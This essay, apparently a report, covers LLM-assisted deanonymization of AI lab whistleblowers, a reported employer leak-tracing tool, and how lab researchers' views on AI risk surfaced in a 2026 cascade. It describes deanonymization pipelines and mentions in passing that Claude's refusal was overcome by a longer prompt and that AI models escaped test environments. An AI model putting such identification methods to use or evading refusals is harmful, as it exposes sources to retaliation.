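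Facts that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. A lab employee might mention her city in one post, the subject of her doctorate in another, and the month she changed jobs in a third. Thousands of people may match each detail, but she may be the only one who matches all three.

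Records can identify a writer even if she has disguised her style and left out every personal detail. Employers log who opens files, and websites store data about who posted what. Florian Ederer and colleagues exploited a flaw in how an anonymous forum for economists generated usernames, and recovered the internet addresses behind 66% of its posts. On LessWrong, a user who had written a popular post once unmasked an anonymous critic. According to *There is an “exploit” against anonymity on LessWrong*, he very likely did it with data the site had exposed.

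### Matching accounts by style

In *Linking Alt Accounts*, the blogger jefftk (2023) tested whether stylometry could expose people with second accounts, or "alts", on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone had already run a simple tool on comments from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and found many alts, including one belonging to the site's founder. In *Show HN*, the thread announcing the tool, one user complained of many false matches but said the tool had found all ten or so of his old accounts.

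jefftk trained his program on half of the data from the two forums and had it try to link accounts in the other half. It linked them consistently, and also identified at least one secret alternate account that he already knew about. He kept the code and results private, and said he had looked at the output only enough to be fairly sure the program worked. Outsiders therefore don't know how often it was wrong.

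Some readers wanted jefftk to publish the whole list, since they saw no reason to protect people who sneakily used several accounts. In a later post, he replied that some people need an alt to report harm without retaliation, while others are so respected that they want a separate account for idle thoughts. A commenter on the original post defended the test by comparing it to security researchers disclosing software flaws. The commenter argued that people with grudges against the community had tried to unmask its members before, so it was better for anonymous writers to learn of the danger this way than from an enemy. Another commenter doubted that the warning would change many people's habits.

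The post probably helped anonymous writers more than it harmed them, because attackers could already see from the Hacker News tool that the method worked. But a warning can only protect what people write afterwards. Hacker News, for example, does not let users delete their old comments, according to *What are the implications of Hacker News alt accounts being revealed?*, a thread about the earlier tool.

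### Searches with language models

Stylometry compares writing styles, whereas Lermen and colleagues mainly used what people write about, which large language models can extract from ordinary posts. They summarised the posts of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 87. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

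Recall is the share of findable people whom a system names correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67%. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. A system that answers only at high confidence will have higher precision and lower recall.

The agent also identified some people who had reason to expect privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. Lermen and colleagues tried the agent on the 33 who had discussed their past research, and judged that it had identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though they could not fully verify those matches.

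For larger searches, they built a four-stage system. A model first summarises what each account reveals about its owner. The system then finds the most similar summaries in a large pool, and a model compares the best candidates and chooses one or none. Finally, the system rates its confidence and gives a name only if the rating is high enough.

Lermen and colleagues measured how many people the system could find at 99% precision. It matched 45% of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, compared with 0.1% for an older method. In another test, they split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, a year apart, as if each person had abandoned one account and opened another. The system correctly matched about a third of the pairs. It found only 2.8% of users from their opinions about films alone.

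People who post more are easier to find. In the film test, at 90% precision, the system found 3% of users who had discussed only one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, and may also have been careless with other personal details. Lermen and colleagues concede this, but argue that a cautious system should make no more false identifications in real use than in their tests.

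### How many innocent people get named

A tool that is rarely wrong about any one person can still flag many innocent people. Suppose a lab wants to know who wrote an anonymous post, and a tool compares the post with writing samples from 100,000 people, one of whom is the author. The tool flags the real author 90% of the time and wrongly flags one in every thousand other people. It will therefore flag about 100 innocent people, and someone picked at random from its list has a less than 1% chance of being the author. To flag just one innocent person on average, the tool would need to make only one such error in 100,000 comparisons.

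Lermen and colleagues' system gives at most one name per search, so a search for one author can accuse only one innocent person. The errors mount up when someone investigates many accounts whose owners may not be in the pool at all. The formula for precision is then

precision = m × r / (m × r + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

where m is the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool, r the share of those that the system matches correctly, w the share that it matches to the wrong person, and f the share of all other accounts for which it gives a name anyway.

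Suppose the lab checks 100,000 forum accounts against a list of its staff, and employees own 100 of them (m = 0.001). If r is 50%, w is 5% and f is 1%, the system links 50 of the employees' accounts to the right person and five to the wrong employee, and it also links 999 strangers' accounts to employees. Fewer than 5% of its matches are correct. If f falls to 0.01%, the system links only about ten strangers' accounts to employees, and 77% of its matches are correct.

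Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This claim is less well supported than their other results. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly name only about one in a million of the accounts that had no match. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, so the system must have made no mistakes on them at that setting. A system that wrongly named one in 2,000 would have about an 8% chance of also making no mistakes in the test, but its precision in a search with so few matches would be below 2%.

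### Chatbots that recognise writers

A single prompt to a chatbot is sometimes enough to identify an author. Piper (2026), the journalist who revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements, reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the author of a 125-word passage from a column she had never published. She had turned off the chatbot's memory, and a friend got the same result on his own computer. The model also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Identifying her from a fantasy novel took about 500 words. The model's explanations were often nonsense, so anyone who used it to accuse a writer could not rely on the reasons it gave.

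Other writers repeated the test. Megan McArdle of *The Washington Post* tried the opening of an unpublished science fiction novel, and Claude needed 1,132 words to name her, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). McArdle and the woman who ran the earlier test have both published a great deal, but Stevens, who calls himself one of the internet's most minor personalities, was also recognisable (*Claude knows who you are*, 2026). Another prolific blogger found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini could all name him from three short texts, including an email, but none could do so from his 2003 college application essays.

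The test failed on Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. For one friend, Claude guessed two other members of the same private chat group, one of whom was Piper. She thinks that friends pick up each other's writing habits. A reader suggested that the model had learned that she often sets this test, which would make her name a good guess. That might explain why it named her for a friend's messages, but not how it recognised McArdle or Stevens. If Piper is right that friends come to write alike, a model that cannot identify an anonymous AI safety researcher may name one of the researcher's colleagues instead.

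The blogger Justis Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, calls the supposed catastrophe for alternative accounts "fake". Piper's failed tests support him for people who have written little in public, probably including most lab employees. But some of the safety researchers with the most to say about AI risk have blogged for years. Piper also expects that within a year or two companies will be able to identify who wrote a detailed anonymous employer review on Glassdoor. Employers already have years of their staff's internal messages, which public chatbots lack.

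### How OpenAI traces leaks

In February 2026 Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff were using a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff gave the model the text of news articles about the company's internal affairs. The model could read internal documents, emails and Slack messages. It looked for files and channels that contained the published information and showed who had access to them.

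The report relied on one anonymous source. The Decoder said it was unclear whether OpenAI had caught anyone this way, and included no reply from the company. According to *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* (Baig, 2026), OpenAI used its own models in October to identify the engineer accused of bugging its meeting room. That case involved alleged spying rather than speech, but it makes the earlier report more plausible.

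Access records become more revealing with each leak. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 200 of whom could open the first leaked document and 150 the second. If access to each document were independent, about six people (200 × 150 / 5,000) could have opened both. If 250 could open a third document, the expected number falls to 0.3, so a source who has leaked all three may be the only person who could open them all. In practice, managers and safety researchers have access to many documents, so they would remain possible suspects after many leaks even if they had never spoken to a journalist. A source who only heard about the documents from a colleague would not appear in the access records.

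AIWI records that legal scholars raised questions about the tool under California labour law, but does not name them or give their questions. American employers may generally read messages on their own systems, and they have good reason to look for anyone passing trade secrets to a rival. The law matters more if the search finds a whistleblower. An engineer might send California's attorney general a document about a catastrophic danger, and a colleague might give the same document to a newspaper. The tool would list both of them, but if the company then fired both, SB 53 could protect only the engineer.

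SB 53 requires an internal channel for anonymous reports, but the reports would not be anonymous in practice if a company ran them through a similar tool.

### What the defences cost

The most common advice, which jefftk gave in 2023, is to have a language model rewrite a text before posting it. This can remove habits such as a preference for "since" over "because", but it leaves the facts, which Lermen and colleagues' system mainly relied on. A model can also be told to remove identifying facts, though studies that Lermen and colleagues cite found that clues often remain. Each fact a whistleblower removes also makes her story less convincing. Writing only that "a safety test went badly" protects her much better than describing the test, but gives readers almost nothing to check.

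A writer who has AI rewrite her prose also loses her own voice. Piper dislikes the thought of a world in which AI rewrites everyone's prose, and the pseudonymous blogger kuranes, in *anonymity anxiety*, refuses to use it at all. Readers who notice that the prose is AI-generated may suspect that the story is too. Most popular chatbots belong to the companies that lab employees might want to criticise, so an OpenAI employee who asks ChatGPT to disguise a complaint about OpenAI is sending the original to her employer.

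Opening a new account for every post leaves less material to match, but it keeps the writer from building a reputation. Some people suggest adding false personal details, which might mislead an investigator but also deceives the readers whose trust she needs. If anyone discovers the deception, they will doubt her true statements as well.

Websites could make it harder to copy posts in bulk, and AI companies could train their models to refuse to identify people. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about refusals because their method consists of steps that look harmless, such as summarising a profile or ranking search results. Claude was reluctant to name the author of Piper's college essay, but a slightly longer prompt overcame this reluctance.

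A better defence for someone with serious inside information is to let someone else write about it. A journalist or an independent evaluator can examine the evidence and publish the conclusion in their own words, so the source's style never appears. The source still has to trust that person, and her name will still be in the access records. AIWI advises people with high-stakes concerns to consult an independent lawyer first and not to rely on their company's promises.

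### Whether people are posting less

Anonymous writers say they are worried. The pseudonymous blogger kuranes feared that criticizing AI, even under a pseudonym, could one day lead an employer to reject a job application, and hesitated to mention having a family because it was one more clue to their identity. Kuranes thought about it for a couple of weeks and decided to keep writing. This single case is evidence of fear but not of withdrawal, though a blogger who had given up would have been less likely to publish a post about it.

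A researcher could get better evidence from forum records by counting posts by pseudonymous and named accounts before and after April 2026, when Piper's results became widely known. People who already use their real names have little new to fear from deanonymisation, so they would serve as the control group that Penney lacked in his study of Wikipedia. The researcher would also have to count how often pseudonymous writers mention their city or job, because some may post as much as before but say less about how they know what they claim.

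## Hidden opinions and what happens when someone speaks first

A researcher who no longer trusts a pseudonym to hide her may still be safer speaking alongside colleagues, because a company can punish one critic more easily than fifty. But few people want to go first, and most are poor judges of how many colleagues agree with them. A group can therefore hold an opinion for years without voicing it, then voice it all at once. This appeared to happen at Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026.

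### Falsified preferences, spirals and shared mistakes

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" and set out his theory of it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Someone deciding what to say in public weighs her influence on the outcome, the approval or punishment she expects, and the satisfaction of being honest. In a large group her influence is usually tiny, so the choice depends on the other two. An engineer who thinks the risk from AI is large will say it is small if she minds her manager's disapproval more than she minds pretending. Silence can have the same effect if everyone in the room takes it for agreement.

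Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster, published her theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. She thought most people fear isolation and keep checking which opinions are gaining ground, so each person who goes quiet can silence others on the same side, without anyone having to say anything false.

Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about other people's opinions, and it can exist whether or not anyone is hiding anything. If eight researchers on a team of ten privately think that AI could well cause a catastrophe, but each of them believes that most of the team disagrees with her, the team is in a state of pluralistic ignorance. If one of the eight tells a meeting that the danger is negligible, she is falsifying her preference, and she might do so even if she knew that seven colleagues shared her private view. A spiral of silence occurs when people's guesses about the majority make them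 quieter, and their quietness makes those guesses more common. It could also silence the team's two sceptics, who would be right to think they were outnumbered.

AI researchers misjudge one another's opinions. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked several hundred specialists in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, for their own views and their guesses about everyone else's. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47%, so doubts about scaling were far more common than respondents thought. This falls just short of pluralistic ignorance, because they expected a roughly even split rather than a majority in favor.

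Correcting such a mistake can change what people do. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, without arguing about whether women should work. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

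The evidence for the spiral of silence is weaker. A meta-analysis by Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan (1997) combined 17 surveys and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between believing that others agree with you and being willing to speak. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. If half of people think the majority agrees with them and half of people speak up, a correlation of 0.10 means 55% of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45% of those who don't.

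Many of these studies asked people what they would do in an imagined conversation, such as one with a stranger on a long train journey. Outspoken people also tend to assume that others agree with them, which may explain some of the correlation. But Matthes and colleagues found a larger effect when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours, which is closer to life at a lab, where colleagues are often friends. The spiral of silence probably exists, but it is too weak on average to explain why a whole profession would keep quiet.

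### Ten employees and their thresholds

A small average effect can still matter when people react to one another in sequence. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. Under the speaker's cost rule, her threshold is the number of people who must speak first for the likely penalty and the awkwardness to become small enough for her to bear.

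Imagine ten employees who all think their lab is moving too fast. The first will say so whatever the others do, so her threshold is 0. The second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, whose threshold is 9. The first speaks, which is enough for the second, and the two of them are enough for the third, until all ten have spoken.

If the second employee's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first employee still speaks, but nobody follows her because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak.

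To find where the process stops in any group, let N(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or lower. Once k people have spoken, N(k) are willing to, and speech stops spreading at the first k where

N(k) = k

In the original team, one person is willing to speak when nobody else has (N(0) = 1), two are willing once one person has spoken (N(1) = 2), and three once two have (N(2) = 3). The number willing to speak equals the number who have spoken only at ten, so the process continues until ten people have spoken. After the change, N(0) and N(1) are both 1, so nobody joins the first speaker and the process stops at one.

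The average threshold is almost the same in the two teams, at 4.5 and 4.6, and all twenty people hold the same opinion. Yet a journalist would find everyone speaking out in one team and only one person, who seems eccentric, speaking out in the other. The difference might come from something as small as a second employee taking out a mortgage. Public statements can therefore shift within days even when private views have stayed the same for years.

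Kuran used a model of this kind to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so quickly in 1989, when almost nobody had predicted it. The model's weakness is that nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so it can be made to fit nearly any sudden change afterwards. Kuran also warned that after the old governments fell, many people who had supported them claimed to have opposed them all along. Similarly, a lab employee who says after a cascade that she was always worried may be telling the truth or adopting the newly popular view.

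### The 2023 statement on extinction

One way to avoid anyone having to speak first is for everyone to speak at once. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

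The organisers wrote on the statement's web page that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They said they wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private.

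The format kept the threshold for signing low because the sentence proposed no law or pause and gave no probability, and the names appeared together. The heads of the three labs had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, published two months earlier, which asked for a six-month halt in training the most powerful models.

For the most famous signatories, "coming-out" was an exaggeration. Sam Altman had written on his blog in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Hinton had left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely. Outsiders learned more about the less famous signatories, few of whom had ever made news with their fears. But a signature didn't show how worried the person was. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could sign as sincerely as someone with a p(doom) of 60%, and an employee with no strong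 view could sign after seeing her chief executive's name on the list.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 6 September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a blog post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He called racing towards it risky and said he favoured slowing down. Two days later Coxon, a researcher who worked on the early stage of training models, posted seven messages on X saying he had resigned from Anthropic.

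Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary, and asked other lab researchers to call for different conditions instead of putting their heads down. He also alleged preference falsification. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he heard them express fear in private.

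He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and new staff have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he therefore left with no Anthropic equity, though he still owned some in OpenAI, where he had worked before. He argued that he no longer had anything to gain by inflating Anthropic's value. He also said he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do to it later. In his posts he warned about where the industry was heading, but gave no evidence of a particular breach.

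Evan Hubinger's reply the same night made the story much bigger. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (getting a system far more capable than people to act as they intend) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

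Next, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution", and two members of the company's safety staff said, also in a personal capacity, that the labs should slow down. On 9 September Paul Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) quotes him as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

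The chief executives followed within the week. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published by 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry had to slow the rate at which it improves models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Altman replied that he agreed, and that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. The blogger Reece (2026), who reproduced the reply in *Pacing the frontier*, remarked that the two men don't agree on very much. On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But as paddo points out, Coxon had floated a ban, while Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing did not mean halting training.

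### Whether either man suffered for it

No public report suggests that Anthropic disciplined Hubinger. Two days after the post, Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Hubinger was still leading the company's work on alignment science. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, so Newton was well placed to know but not a disinterested source. In any case, punishing Hubinger would have become awkward once Anthropic's chief executive had largely agreed with the man Hubinger was defending.

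Critics called Hubinger's post a blunder or a sales pitch, which is criticism rather than harassment. The attacks on Coxon were more personal, and correcting a mistake in his argument would not have stopped them. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) describes an attempt to assassinate Coxon's character, apparently by people on the political right. Its author, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, thinks it absurd to expect human extinction by 2030, so he had no reason to flatter Coxon. He had seen lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, possibly copied from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. Neither Marcus nor anyone else quoted here mentions threats of violence against Coxon.

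Some of the questions about Coxon were fair. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo. Later that month, Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026) posted the allegation to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, which includes no response from Coxon. If the allegation is true, he misled people about his publicity, but that would not affect what Hubinger and Marks said about their own beliefs.

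### A broken silence or a bigger audience

Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a "preference cascade", Kuran's process in which people reveal hidden views as others do the same. If he is right, the people who spoke in September should have said something they had previously kept to themselves, whereas if only the audience had changed, they should have mostly repeated what they had said before. Most of them had long public records to compare against.

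| Speaker | September 2026 | Already on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and no plan yet for superintelligence | Similar warnings for years. In a 2022 talk he guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us would do so |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees, and wants slower progress | In 2025, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" |
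| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | "Extreme caution" | July's letter on pacing, and his own blog post two days before Coxon's resignation |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The labs need to pace the frontier | His 2015 blog post and the 2023 statement |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI's board | Could lose control of AI irreversibly, and soon | In 2023, a 22% chance of an AI takeover |
| Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, Anthropic | Coxon's account is broadly right | Neither was widely known outside the field |

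Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing any secret about what the industry's leaders believed. He attributed the reaction to timing, as it followed several incidents in which AI models had escaped from their test environments.

The audience was certainly larger this time. Coxon's first post had drawn 159 million views by 10 September and 169 million by the 13th, and Hubinger's reply had drawn 41 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his drew about 1 million. X counts every time it displays a post, so fewer people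 saw each one than these figures suggest, but Coxon's post drew nearly thirty times as many views as Leike's, a gap too large for repeat views to explain.

Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to anger about data centres. Organised opposition to them barely existed when Leike resigned, and public opinion in polls turned against them at about the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of Americans surveyed by Reuters/Ipsos thought building them rapidly was a bad thing. People who already disliked the industry were more willing to believe the worst about it. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

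paddo gives the credit to Coxon's colleagues instead. After earlier resignations the company's other staff had stayed silent, whereas this time they confirmed the story, with a number attached. That must have helped, since a reader can dismiss one man who has quit but not so easily the people he left behind. But more than 1,100 lab employees, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed the letter on pacing in July, and it caused nothing like the same alarm. Insiders' agreement was not enough without a public ready to listen and a claim that a stranger could grasp at once.

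A third explanation, which fits some of the speakers better than the other two, is that they had recently changed their minds and so hadn't been hiding their new opinion. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced of the need to slow down only over the past few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. According to Semafor, Christiano had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and end up safe, but now thought a disaster could come soon. His 22% estimate in 2023 suggests that he had never been quite so confident.

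The evidence that a silence was broken therefore consists mainly of what Coxon and Marks said about other people. Both had worked among the executives they described, but neither named anyone or gave an example of an executive who had told a reporter one thing and colleagues another. A public estimate of 25% also hardly sounds like an attempt to seem unalarmed. The companies' stock market filings will provide one test. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and Nolan notes that they must describe the risks to investors in their prospectuses, where a misleading omission can bring a lawsuit. If an executive had been playing down the danger in interviews, the prospectus would probably describe it as more serious than the interviews did.

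A larger audience, then, explains most of what happened, but some lab employees also seem to have become more willing to say what their colleagues believe. Hubinger had previously spoken only for himself. In September he wrote that "we" believe it, Marks said the same of AI developers in general, and no senior colleague contradicted them. Outsiders, and perhaps some employees, learned how widespread the view was inside the labs, and that kind of information dispels pluralistic ignorance. Every lab employee named here as joining in worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, so there is no sign that staff at the other frontier labs felt any freer.

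The number of people who spoke up also doesn't show how much evidence they had. Suppose each of ten employees has private evidence about whether the danger is serious, and this evidence points the right way two times in three. The first two both say publicly that it is serious. The third has evidence that it isn't, but if she started out undecided and trusts her colleagues' judgement as much as her own, she should still put the odds at two to one in favour of danger (2 × 2 × ½). So she agrees with them, and everyone after her does the same. All ten raise the alarm based on two people's evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process, the availability cascade, in which people come to find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false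 one, so the reach of Coxon's post isn't evidence that he was right.

### Whether the most extreme claims travelled furthest

Nathan Lambert, who researches language models and writes a newsletter about them, agrees that the public had become more receptive by September, after years in which warnings about AI risk had little effect. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) writes with concern that some of the most extreme views, those that give mass extinction a moderate probability, were the ones that reached the masses. He says this happened because fear sells. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that AI-assisted attacks on power grids or with biological weapons deserve a serious debate.

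Extreme wording alone does not make a claim spread. Sharma's post was about as dark as Coxon's and reached about 1 million views, and Hubinger's 2022 remark went almost unnoticed. The two days before Coxon's resignation offer a fairer comparison, because the public's mood can hardly have changed between the Sunday and the Tuesday. Pachocki, who is far more senior than Coxon, had warned about the same danger "in less lacerating terms", as Newton puts it, but existential risk moved to the centre of public conversation only after Coxon's post. This supports Lambert, though Coxon also had a more newsworthy personal story because he gave up his job, while Pachocki wrote an essay and kept his.

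Some experts gave calmer views that week. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, who declined to predict the future but said that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. A reader who saw only Hubinger's figure would not have known that people who had studied the same break-ins drew a milder conclusion.

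Lambert believes that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's view, though Lambert is not sure they are a majority. He also thinks many of them, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch. He and his friends outside the two companies find that people there work with a "religious energy". If he is right, some of the lab employees who warned about AI risk may have been conforming to their colleagues while appearing to defy their employer. The employees hiding their opinions would then be those who thought the fear excessive. They had even less reason to speak after a week in which their chief executives and several safety leaders had all called for caution.

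### Joint letters and escrows

A joint letter spreads the risk of speaking. If OpenAI had dismissed three people at random over July's letter, each of its 394 signatories would have had a less than 1% chance of losing their job. But an employer would not choose at random, and it could wait and give another reason later. Colleagues would find such a dismissal as hard to judge as those of October 2026.

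Somebody still has to sign first, and whoever organises the letter has to approach colleagues who might report her. An information escrow deals with this by keeping each name or disclosure sealed until enough matching ones arrive. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in 2012. Callisto, a nonprofit that began working with American colleges in 2015, uses an escrow for reports of sexual assault. A student can record what happened to her and choose to have it passed on only if someone else names the same attacker.

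An escrow could get everyone to speak in the team of ten where only one employee did. Suppose it publishes the names once three people have signed. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs, and so do the two with a threshold of 2, since each knows that her name will appear only beside at least two others. Publishing those three names is enough for the employee with a threshold of 3 to speak, and soon all ten have spoken. If the organisers instead set the number at two, only the first employee will sign, and if they set it at ten, one person on holiday can prevent publication.

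The pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities, proposed in 2026, works on this principle. Such a scheme works better for opinions than for facts. Everyone who signs a sentence about extinction has endorsed the same words, so a computer can count the signatures. Two engineers who saw the same safety test being skipped may describe it so differently that a person has to read both accounts to notice that they match. By then the engineers have given confidential information to an outsider, which OpenAI's policy treats as misconduct unless the law protects the disclosure. They would be safer if a lawyer or a regulator ran the escrow.

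An employer might also file false entries until the system releases the real ones. The organisers can make this harder by checking that each signatory is an employee and by contacting signatories privately before publishing anything. But they can't rule it out, because managers are employees too.

People who sign an escrow without seeing the other names can't copy them, so ten sealed signatures are better evidence of ten separate judgements than a cascade of ten posts on X. But an escrow counts only those who agree with its text. To find out how many employees share Hubinger's estimate, a lab could let an independent pollster ask everyone for a number in a secret ballot and publish the full range of answers. Employees who write 0.1% would then count as much as those who write 30%.

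## Whose views reach the public, and in which direction they are skewed

Without a secret ballot, the public has to judge expert opinion by the experts it happens to hear, and they may differ from the rest. A distortion of this kind is called a selection effect. The claim that silence has distorted the public picture of AI risk has four premises:

1. Some groups of experts face more pressure than others over what they say.
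2. The pressure changes what they say in public.
3. The people it silences hold different views from the people who speak.
4. Audiences cannot correct for the difference.

If all four are true, the public is wrong about what experts think, though it could be either too alarmed or too calm.

Unlike tenured professors, lab employees can lose jobs and shares at the lab for speaking publicly. Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly because of its limits on what he could publish. Nobody knows how many other employees have kept their views to themselves.

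Much less is known about whether people who stay silent disagree with those who speak. If a contract silences alarmed and untroubled employees at the same rate, the public hears fewer people but the same mix of opinions.

### How speaking rates change the picture

Suppose 40% of experts are very worried about AI risk, and 5% of the worried speak publicly, compared with 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 experts, 20 worried experts and 60 others speak, so the worried make up 25% of the voices heard. If instead 15% of the worried and 5% of the rest speak, there are 60 worried voices and 30 others, and the worried make up 67%.

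Only the ratio between the two speaking rates matters:

worried voices / other voices = (worried experts / other experts) × (speaking rate of the worried / speaking rate of the rest)

The ratio of worried voices to others is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 in the first case and 2/3 × 3 = 2 in the second.

An audience has to infer how many experts are worried from the voices it hears, without knowing how often worried experts speak compared with the rest. If half of the voices are worried, the true share of worried experts could be 67% (if they speak half as often as the rest) or 25% (if they speak three times as often).

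Some experts also reach more people than others. Suppose 40% of experts are worried, and they speak half as often as the rest, but each of their statements reaches four times as many people. The audience would then hear four worried messages for every three others (2/3 × 1/2 × 4 = 4/3), or 57% of the total. The public would overestimate how many experts are worried, even though worried experts were holding back.

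The calculation also leaves out preference falsification, because it treats everyone who speaks as candid.

### The case that silence hides alarm

The people who know most about unreleased models work at the frontier labs, and they have the most to lose by speaking publicly. Confidentiality and review before publication tend to hold back bad test results more than good ones, so the evidence outsiders see is more reassuring than the full set of results. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon and Samuel Marks both suggested that senior people at the labs were more frightened than their public remarks implied.

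Some reporting supports them. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost every AI leader its reporters asked in private said their greatest fear was a pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. They said this publicly too, but "in more careful ways". The difference was mostly in tone, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons a month earlier.

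The weak point in this argument is the assumption that inside knowledge is frightening. An engineer who watches a model make foolish mistakes every day may be calmer than the people who read about it. The risk of speaking also depends on the kind of alarm. An employee can safely repeat a fear that her chief executive has already voiced, but she takes a much bigger risk if she says that her employer skipped a test.

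### The case that silence hides calm

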